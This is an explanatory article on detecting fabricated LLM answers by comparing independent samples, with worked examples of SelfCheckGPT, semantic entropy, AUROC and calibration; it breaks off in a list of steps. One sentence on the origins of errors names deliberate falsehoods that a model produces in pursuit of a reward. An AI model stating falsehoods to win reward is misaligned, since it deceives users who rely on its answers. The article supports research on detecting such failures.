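# Detecting fabricated answers by disagreement between samples, compared with stated confidence, length and hedging

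## What is a fabricated answer, and which signs might give it away?

A large language model is a program that writes by continuing the text it receives. People use these models to look up facts, and when a model lacks a fact, it often produces an answer anyway, written as fluently as a true one. Researchers usually classify these answers as "hallucinations", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as plausible but false statements. A reader who had to ask the question is unlikely to notice the error, so much research looks for warning signs that don't require knowing the right answer.

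In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, "What was the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation?" None of the models searched the web. Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, and his thesis title is public, but few people have reason to mention it. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, replied that he completed the dissertation in 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University, under the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The answer sounds plausible for Kalai and his field, but both the title and the year are wrong.

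Four signs might have warned the reader. The first is disagreement between replies when the question is asked again in a fresh conversation. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, asked about the same dissertation, gave three different titles, all of them false. The second is stated confidence, such as "90%", which the reader can get by asking the model how sure it is. The third is length and detail, though it is unclear what they indicate. The reply included a year and a university that the question didn't ask for, and a reader could see these as signs of knowledge or of invention. The fourth is hedging, with phrases such as "I think" or "possibly", and this reply had none. Checking for disagreement takes several replies, but the other signs can be found in just one if it includes a confidence figure.

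### Tokens, temperature and samples

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. So for any question the model defines a probability distribution over complete answers, and the reply a user sees is one draw from it.

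Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution over possible next tokens. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T and gives the token a weight of exp(z/T). The token's probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token. Repeated answers are then nearly identical whether or not the model has the fact, so comparing them doesn't help detect fabrication.

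A sample is one complete answer drawn from this distribution. Samples are independent when the same model generates each one from the same prompt, without the other answers in its context. Typing "are you sure?" into the same chat does not produce an independent sample, because the model's input now includes its first answer. Experimenters usually change only the random seed (the number that starts the random draws) between samples. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) drew three answers per question this way in *The Detectability Gap*, using a temperature of 0.8 for the models that write token by token.

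Kalai and colleagues did something similar by hand. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A language model always produces some token, even when it lacks the relevant fact, because the probabilities it samples from always sum to 1. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training favours a plausible continuation over a true one, and the most probable continuation for an unknown fact is still a confident-looking answer. Developers can, however, make "I don't know" a more likely continuation. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes models that mostly abstain on factual questions they cannot answer correctly. In the same comparison, most of the other open models and two of the three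 frontier models answered almost every such question with a guess.

### Where wrong answers come from

A fabricated answer is a specific claim that a model produces without stored knowledge or a source to support it, whether or not the claim is true. Most fabrications are false because there are many more wrong answers than right ones, but a blind guess at a birthday still has about one chance in 365 of being right. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on training models to be factual and honest, sorts outputs by whether the model had the knowledge and by whether it answered correctly, answered incorrectly or refused. One of its six categories, "unknown but answered correctly", covers such correct guesses.

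Wrong answers also have other origins, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) distinguish three in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The first is a misconception learned from erroneous training data, where the model has absorbed a common mistake much as it would absorb a fact. The second is a reasoning failure, which can happen even when the model has all the information it needs. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten independent trials it answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer, 1, can be read from the question. The third is a deliberate falsehood, which a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

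These borders are less clear than the list suggests, because a model can hold a fact and still answer incorrectly. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) showed this by changing the prompt around questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, gave "pentahedron" as the name for a solid with five flat faces, but gave "pentagon" when the prompt opened with a request for factual and precise answers. Models got between 4% and 24% of such questions wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. These errors are not fabrications in the sense used here, because the model had the relevant knowledge.

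The line between misconception and invention is also blurred. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes wrong answers that follow a strong but spurious association with the question's subject from those with no such association. A spurious association is a kind of stored material, so whether a wrong answer is a misconception or an invention seems to depend on how much the answer relies on one.

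### Unstable errors, stable errors and "confabulation"

An outside observer can see a model's replies but not how the model produced them. When Darshan and colleagues asked "What sport does Masahito Noto play?", all three samples were baseball, but the correct answer is football. When they asked for the composer of *The Mission*, the samples were "various", James Horner and The Doors, but the correct answer is Ennio Morricone. From here on, an unstable error is a wrong answer that changes from sample to sample, like the composers, and a stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats, like baseball.

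These terms describe a model's behaviour, which only partly indicates whether an answer is fabricated, because "fabricated" refers to the answer's origin. Researchers measure disagreement because they would expect a misconception to be stable across samples and an invention to vary. But "baseball" could easily be a guess too, perhaps a default for an athlete with a Japanese name. Darshan and colleagues warn that their two groups do not imply different mechanisms inside the model.

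The research literature also uses the word "confabulation", which is easy to misread. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct variant of the KRAS protein, G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford group behind the paper, describes the test as asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

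Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, a confident error that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Under the 2026 definition, a wrong answer about sotorasib is not a confabulation, because another sample gets it right. "Baseball" would be one if every rewording also failed, but it is not one under the 2024 definition. Kalai's birthday might qualify under both, since Kim and colleagues allow the wrong answer to vary as long as the right one never appears. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, keeps the older sense but narrows it to varying answers whose tokens also had low probability. Anyone comparing results across these papers has to check which meaning each one uses.

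### AUROC and calibration

Studies of warning signs mostly report one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

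In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) checked whether unprompted hedges separate wrong answers from right ones in five open models. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). But if we compare one wrong answer with one right answer and check only whether each contains a hedge, about seven pairs in ten are ties, usually because neither answer has one. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 using a slightly finer, three-level code for hedging.

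Calibration is a different property, and it applies to signals expressed as probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. If it gives ten answers with 90% confidence each and only five are right, it is overconfident by 40 percentage points.

A signal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. A model that gives 50% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence can't help the reader pick out the wrong half. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is very poorly calibrated if it makes many mistakes. Darshan and colleagues found that confidence failed on both measures when they tested LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole text over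 repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. On trivia questions, its internal confidence averaged 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.502, and confidence differed from accuracy by 0.52 on average.

### What the labels record

Computing an AUROC requires a label for each answer. For nearly all of these figures, researchers labelled answers "right" or "wrong" by comparing them with a short reference answer, which is easy to do but doesn't show whether the model had the fact. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) calls this dependence on correctness a critical limitation of the field.

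The comparison can be crude. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) counts an answer as factual if the reference string occurs anywhere in it and as a hallucination otherwise, so an honest refusal normally counts as a hallucination. Darshan and colleagues call a question hallucinated only when none of the three samples contains the reference answer. The sotorasib example, which has both right and wrong samples, would not count as a hallucination under that rule.

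Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 question-and-answer pairs. On a subset of 300, two human annotators agreed strongly with each other (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while agreement between each automatic method and a human was much lower. One recurring error was marking a correct answer as hallucinated because it included a true detail missing from the short reference answer. This error could distort any test of length as a warning sign, since longer answers have more room for such details.

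Even with flawless labels, "wrong" would be a poor stand-in for "fabricated". If 40 of 100 answers were wrong, 30 of them fabrications and 10 misconceptions, a detector that flagged every fabrication and nothing else would score only 0.875 against the right-or-wrong labels, because it does not separate the misconceptions from the right answers. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about semantic entropy, their measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings, and describe their results as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors. As a measure of fabrication detection, the score can also be too high. A disagreement-based detector's score rises when it catches an unstable miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has nothing to do with missing knowledge, though it falls when the detector flags a lucky guess.

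*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that, across 16 models, the scores from detection methods distinguished answers that changed with the wording of the prompt from answers that did not. The scores were much worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

One remedy is to label directly what a model knows, as some studies have tried to do. In their 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues took six answers to each question, one at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They treated the fact as missing if the correct answer never appeared and as known if it appeared every time, and they left out everything in between. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, concede that it is unclear whether tests of this kind capture what a model has stored. The labels are also not independent of disagreement, the signal they are supposed to check, because a fact counts as known only if the repeated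 samples agree on it.

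## Why does a made-up answer change when the question is asked again?

When a model has learned a fact well, it puts most of its probability on one answer, so repeated samples usually agree. When it hasn't, the question still makes clear what kind of answer is needed, such as a year, a surname or the name of a journal. The model then spreads its probability over many plausible answers of that kind, so the answer often changes from one sample to the next.

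Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi appears so often in its training text. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the model may well write a wrong one. They found a loose association between improbable wording and error in 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, 73% of which contained errors. When they ranked the sentences by how improbable their tokens were, the inaccurate ones tended to come first, with an average precision of about 83%, compared with 73% for a random order.

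Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, what the protein stard10 does, and its answers varied. One answer described the protein as a negative regulator of the mTOR pathway, and another as a negative regulator of meiotic recombination. A third gave it a role in the cell's internal skeleton, and a fourth in breaking down fats. The protein transfers lipids, so only the last answer is close. All four look like correct descriptions of a protein, but the model seems to have had little information about this one.

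### Learning the type before the fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, including birthplace, university and employer, none of which a model could work out from the others. The models first learned how common each answer was overall, such as how often each city occurred as a birthplace. Their performance then stalled at the "no knowledge baseline", the best possible score for a model that has the overall distribution but no information about any individual. Only later did they learn which birthplace belonged to which person. If asked repeatedly for one person's birthplace, a model at the baseline would name different cities about as often as they occur in the data.

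Large models have learned many individual facts, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they will always miss some. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can't infer it from other people's. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model (one not yet trained to be an assistant) will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

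Some evidence also comes from inside a model. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". The model adds up contributions from several components. Some respond to "is in the country of" and raise the probability of many countries, largely regardless of the landmark. Others respond to "Colosseum" and raise the probability of related words, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Both groups raise "Italy", so it ranks highest. Without the contribution from "Colosseum", the model would only favour countries in general, which would explain why made-up answers are of the right type but vary. This explanation is an inference, because the study only used prompts for which the model ranked the correct answer among its top ten.

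The guesses are unlikely to be spread evenly. In Pythia, the components that respond to "has the capital city" favoured mostly the same cities whichever country the prompt named. Guesses about an unknown subject could therefore lean towards a default, and Masahito Noto's supposed career in baseball may be an example. Zucchet and colleagues also found that, after learning facts about some people, their models made overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data. The models were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data, and detecting fabrication by disagreement depends on that difference.

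### How often two samples agree

Suppose the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. Two independent samples both give the first answer with probability p₁ × p₁, both give the second with probability p₂ × p₂, and so on down the list. The chance that they agree is the sum:

P(agree) = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The chance that two samples give the same year is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the years. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 20 years, each year has a probability of 0.05 and the sum is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, so one pair in 20 matches. If the model gives one year a probability of 0.95, the sum is at least 0.95² = 0.9025, so about nine pairs in ten match. The chance that three samples all match is the sum of the cubes.

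| How the model spreads its probability | Two samples agree | Three samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at 0.95, the rest scattered | 90% | 86% |
| 20 answers at 0.05 each | 5% | 0.25% |
| One answer at 0.5, one at 0.2, six at 0.05 | 31% | 13% |
| One answer at 0.7, nine sharing the other 0.3 | 50% | 34% |
| Two answers at 0.5 each | 50% | 25% |

A model can strongly favour one answer even when there is no fact to know. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit from 0 to 9 in separate conversations, and it answered 7 about 70% of the time. Two samples would therefore agree about half the time, compared with one time in ten if the answers were evenly spread. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a comparison of short answers from 105 models, reports that one model named gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight runs. So agreement doesn't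 prove that a model has stored a fact, because it may only be repeating a favourite guess.

Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of fabrication. "Name a cheese" has many right answers, so samples can differ without any of them being wrong. Even when a question has only one right answer, a model that gives that answer a probability of 0.95 will produce a mismatch in about one pair of samples out of ten.

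Comparing samples also works better for open-ended questions. A yes-or-no question allows only two answers, so two samples agree at least half the time even if the model is guessing. If the answer is a name or a date, there are many more possibilities, so guesses can differ more often.

### What one reply, or a temperature of zero, hides

A reply of "1987" looks the same whether the model gave that year a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. Token probabilities would show the difference, but as Manakul and colleagues point out, some providers don't expose them. Asking the question repeatedly at a temperature above zero can also show the difference, and it requires only the text of the answers.

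When a model's guesses are not equally likely, lowering the temperature makes its samples agree more often. One model in the table gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.5. If each answer is a single token, two samples from that model agree 31% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probability of the most likely answer rises to 82%, and two samples agree 69% of the time. At 0, all samples agree, even if the most likely answer was only slightly more likely than the others. In their main experiment, Manakul and colleagues used a temperature of 0 to generate the passage they wanted to check, then drew 20 more samples at a temperature of 1 to compare with it.

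Hosted models' answers vary slightly even at a temperature of 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. Such a small change could change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. This variation doesn't come from random draws from the model's distribution, so the amount of it doesn't measure how widely the model's guesses spread.

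### Why each answer needs a fresh conversation

Multiplying the two probabilities in the formula above is valid only if the samples are independent. Experiments suggest that when earlier answers are in the model's context, later ones can be either more alike or more varied.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested how often models changed an answer after receiving advice. Models changed it 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer and 33.2% when the experimenters hid it. Under these conditions, a made-up answer could look stable because the model could see that it had already given it.

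Vo and colleagues found the opposite effect when they repeated a question without adding any advice. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations, then 30 times in a row in one conversation. When asked for random digits in the single conversation, GPT-4o gave each digit about 10% of the time. This is not very surprising, since its earlier answers were still in the conversation. But its answers also became more varied on hard multiple-choice questions with one right answer, such as the 50th decimal digit of pi. The share of its most common answer fell from about 0.68 to 0.39 on average on these questions, but barely changed on easy ones.

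Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, similarly got more varied responses when a model listed several in one pass, or wrote them one after another with the earlier ones in view, than when they sampled each one separately. Because the request calls for variety, asking a chatbot for "five possible answers" is a poor substitute for asking the question five times. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the task and the wording, so an observer can't simply correct for it afterwards. It is safer to open a new conversation for each answer, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off.

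### The invented-references study

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested repeated questioning as a way to detect references to books and articles that don't exist. They chose 200 computer science topics at random and asked each of six models to list five existing references per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. All six models are several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

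For each title, the researchers asked the model that had produced it who the authors were, three times in separate sessions at a temperature of 1. The same model then estimated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, and the average overlap became the title's score. The researchers took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives ask people open-ended questions separately. For comparison, they also asked the model directly whether the reference existed, ten times for each of three wordings, and recorded how often it answered yes.

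For GPT-4, the overlap between author lists separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878. The paper also lists individual scores for random samples of 30 real and 30 invented titles from GPT-4 and from ChatGPT, which at the time ran GPT-3.5. Counting them gives a more concrete picture:

| Titles, as labelled by Bing | No overlap (0) | Some overlap | Full overlap (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
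| GPT-4, invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 9 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, invented | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 11 | 11 |

Most invented titles scored 0, as we would expect if the model made up different authors each time. But the researchers also gave a 0 when a reply listed no authors, for example because the model responded that it could not find the reference. Some of the zeros may therefore come from such replies, which help identify invented titles but are not evidence that made-up answers change when the question is asked again.

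The test can also flag a real reference as suspect, because a model can reproduce a title without having learned who wrote it. The real titles with a score of 0 are examples. ChatGPT had this problem more often than GPT-4 in these samples.

Some invented titles also got the same authors each time. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The model had no correct answer to learn, but the invented title was so strongly associated with that pair of names that the probability stayed concentrated on them.

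For GPT-4, asking directly worked about as well as the author questions, with an AUROC of 0.887 for the best wording of the direct question. The author questions did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method worked well for the three weaker models. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model, which suggests that they catch somewhat different errors.

### In what sense is the signal external?

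Asking a model directly whether a reference exists relies on the model's own judgment. If an observer instead asks several times who wrote it, they only need to count how often the answers match. This doesn't require the model to report its uncertainty accurately or the observer to see its internal workings. That could be an advantage if training rewards confident guessing, since such training can remove the hedges from an answer without supplying the missing fact.

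Agrawal and colleagues relied on the model to compare the lists of authors. This is much easier for a model than judging its own knowledge, and another program or a person could do it instead. But a model that compares lists badly would make the score unreliable.

A more basic limit is that disagreement between samples depends on what the model has learned, even though it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. Suppose a model gives a false answer with probability 0.95. Ten independent samples will all repeat it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), as often as they would repeat a true answer with the same probability. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution, but it adds no new evidence about the world because every sample comes from the same model.

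*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared repeated samples from one model with answers from several. Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, produced 12 candidate solutions to each of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The most common answer among the 12 was correct for 36.7% of the problems. When a panel of separately trained models chose among the same candidates, its choice was correct for 56.7%, the highest score possible with those candidates. Liu's explanation is that one model tends to repeat its own mistakes, whereas different models give different wrong answers. The gain was only six problems, though, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it was 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

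Errors from different models are not fully independent either, since developers often train models in similar ways. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judged other models' output and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For these ten judges it gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the paper's figure.

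The overlap can be much larger. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%. The multiple-choice format probably explains some of the overlap, because it leaves few wrong answers to choose from. In Liu's experiments, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer for 14.3% of the questions in a ten-option multiple-choice test, but for none of the AIME problems, which require a number.

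Liu compared mixed panels of models with repeated samples from a single model, using groups with similar individual accuracy. A mixed panel could get more answers right, but agreement among one model's samples could be the better guide to whether the chosen answer was correct.

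## How is disagreement between samples turned into a score?

Sentences are harder to compare than random digits, where two answers match only if they are the same character. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" have the same meaning, but a program that only compares strings would count them as three different answers.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide these methods into two steps. The comparison step measures how much each pair of answers agrees, and the summary step combines the comparisons into one number. Researchers have mostly tried to improve the summary step, but Hoche and colleagues argue that poor comparisons harm the results more than poor summaries do.

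SelfCheckGPT (2023) and semantic entropy (2023 and 2024) are still common reference points. Their original scores come from models that are several generations old, so those scores are best treated as historical results.

### SelfCheckGPT: one answer against twenty others

SelfCheckGPT starts with the answer a user would see. Manakul and colleagues draw N further samples from the same prompt (20 in their main test) and score each sentence of the original answer from 0 (supported by the samples) to 1 (unsupported). They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with a sample, and the two best use a language model to make the comparison.

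The contradiction score uses a small model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model reads a sample followed by the sentence and produces a raw score for each of these three verdicts. The method ignores the "neither" verdict and computes:

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

Here z_c is the raw score for contradiction and z_e is the raw score for entailment, which means that the sentence follows from the sample. The sentence's final score is the average over all the samples:

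S = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / N

Leaving out "neither" keeps the formula simple but can distort the result. Suppose the NLI model's raw scores are 5 for "neither", 1 for contradiction and 0 for entailment, which clearly indicates that the two texts are unrelated. Leaving out "neither" raises the probability of contradiction from about 2% to 73%.

The yes/no score uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. The judge reads a sample and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is again the average:

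S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If the judge answers "yes" for 4 of 20 samples, "no" for 15 and gives an unusable answer for one, which counts as half, the score is 15.5 / 20, or about 0.78. The judge has to be reasonably capable, since Manakul and colleagues found that a smaller GPT-3 model and the first LLaMA could not do the comparison well enough.

The yes/no score wrongly counts omission as disagreement. Suppose a biography correctly mentions its subject's brother, but only two of the 20 samples mention him. The other 18 don't support the sentence, so a careful judge answers "no" 18 times and the sentence scores 0.9, even though no sample contradicts it. This matters more for long answers, where samples can include different facts.

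### The test on GPT-3's biographies

Manakul and colleagues tested these scores on the 1,908 GPT-3 sentences described earlier. The sentences come from 238 passages, mostly about people, whose subjects were chosen for their long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Human annotators labelled 761 sentences as majorly inaccurate, 631 as containing a minor inaccuracy and 516 as accurate. The main test combined the two inaccurate groups as "non-factual".

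The test uses AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, instead of AUROC. To compute it, one sorts the sentences from most to least suspect and flags them one by one from the top. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are non-factual, and recall is the share of all non-factual sentences flagged so far. AUC-PR is roughly the average precision as recall goes from 0 to 100%. A random order gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of non-factual sentences in the data, so the baseline here is 72.96%, not 50%.

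| How the sentences are ranked | AUC-PR, finding non-factual sentences | AUC-PR, finding factual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.96 | 27.04 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.21 | 53.97 |
| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.51 | 50.46 |
| Rarest word, counted across the samples | 85.63 | 58.47 |
| Contradiction score | 92.50 | 66.08 |
| Yes/no score | 93.42 | 67.09 |

For non-factual sentences, the yes/no score closes about 76% of the gap between a random ranking and a perfect one, while the best ranking by token probability closes about 54%. The word-counting method is simple but works surprisingly well. It counts how often each word of a sentence occurs in the samples and scores the sentence by its rarest word.

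Finding serious errors in partly accurate passages was harder. When Manakul and colleagues excluded passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely and looked only for major inaccuracies, the yes/no score fell to 53.19, compared with 29.72 for a random order.

They also had the judge compare each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the samples. This barely changed the result for non-factual sentences (93.59 instead of 93.42) but improved it more for factual ones (73.11 instead of 67.09). For these biographies, GPT-3's own samples were nearly as useful for catching errors as a short reference text. However, a single paragraph is a limited reference because it leaves out many true details.

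Newer judges have changed the score very little. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) got 94.00 on the same biographies with GPT-4o as the judge. But the biographies and samples still came from GPT-3, so the result is weak evidence of how detectable a current model's fabrications are.

### Semantic entropy: how widely the meanings spread

Semantic entropy measures disagreement by drawing several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy of the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024.

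Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate why grouping answers by meaning matters with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the two Paris answers form one group with a probability of 0.9, so the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

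The method puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" each follow from the other. The check has to include the question because "Paris" isn't a complete claim without it. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 for this step, giving it the question and two answers and asking whether one entails the other. The program takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

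The semantic entropy of a question is then:

SE = −[P(C₁) ln P(C₁) + P(C₂) ln P(C₂) + …]

P(C₁) is the probability of the first group, and so on. If the provider gives token probabilities, a group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which are below 1, so longer answers have lower probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use an average per token instead of the product, then rescale the groups' values to add up to 1.

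A simpler version uses only counts. If n₁ of M samples fall into the first group, that group's probability is n₁ / M. Farquhar and colleagues call this version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performed about as well as the one that uses token probabilities.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The group of 4 contributes −0.4 × ln 0.4, or 0.367. The group of 3 contributes 0.361, and each single answer contributes 0.230. The total is about 1.42 nats. If nine samples agree and one differs, the total is 0.095 + 0.230, or about 0.33. The table adds a few more cases, along with the share of the 45 possible pairs of samples that agree:

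| Groups among ten samples | Semantic entropy (nats) | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 44% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1.42 | 20% |
| Ten different answers | 2.30 | 0% |

The two measures mostly rank the cases the same way, but they order the third and fourth rows differently. A model with one common answer and three rare ones looks less certain by entropy than a model split evenly between two answers, but slightly more certain by pairs. Entropy gives more weight to rare answers, so a few odd samples raise it more.

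Ten samples can't give an entropy above ln 10, or 2.30 nats, however uncertain the model is. But a model that guesses evenly among 20 years has a true entropy of ln 20, or about 3.00 nats. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) includes an estimate that also uses counts but allows for meanings that haven't appeared in the samples.

Entropy figures from different papers are not always comparable. The 2023 paper estimated entropy as a plain average of −ln P(C) over the groups, without weighting each group by its probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 1.20 nats, while the weighted average is 0.33 nats.

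Semantic entropy also differs from SelfCheckGPT in giving one score to the whole question, which every answer shares. In the example with groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, the most common answer gets the same 1.42 as each answer that appeared only once. SelfCheckGPT scores individual sentences, so a claim that 4 of 10 samples support would get 0.6, and one that a single sample supports would get 0.9.

### The original results for short answers

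Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, real Google searches, life sciences and simple maths word problems. They ran six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 test questions from each set, giving 30 combinations of model and question set. For each question, they drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 to compute the entropy. They also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 labelled right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer.

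| Method | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model judges whether its own answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy: computed without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Trained probe: a classifier that reads the model's internal state | 0.687 |

An AUROC of 0.790 means that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one in about four pairs out of five. The AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for all the model families and sizes tested. The gap of about 0.1 over naive entropy is the most direct evidence for grouping answers by meaning, since naive entropy also measures how much the model's wording varies.

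The trained probe's score in the table is for questions like those it was trained on, and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe can in principle detect stable errors, which semantic entropy can't, yet the probe scored lower. They conclude that unstable errors made up a large share of these models' mistakes. This is plausible for the models they tested, but a model with more knowledge could have a different mix of errors.

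### Cutting a long answer into claims

Two biographies of the same person can agree on some claims and differ on others, so grouping whole biographies by meaning would put nearly every one in its own group. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem, because one version of the next sentence may be about the person's family and another about their career. That difference reflects uncertainty about what to mention next rather than uncertainty about the facts.

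Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the program computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
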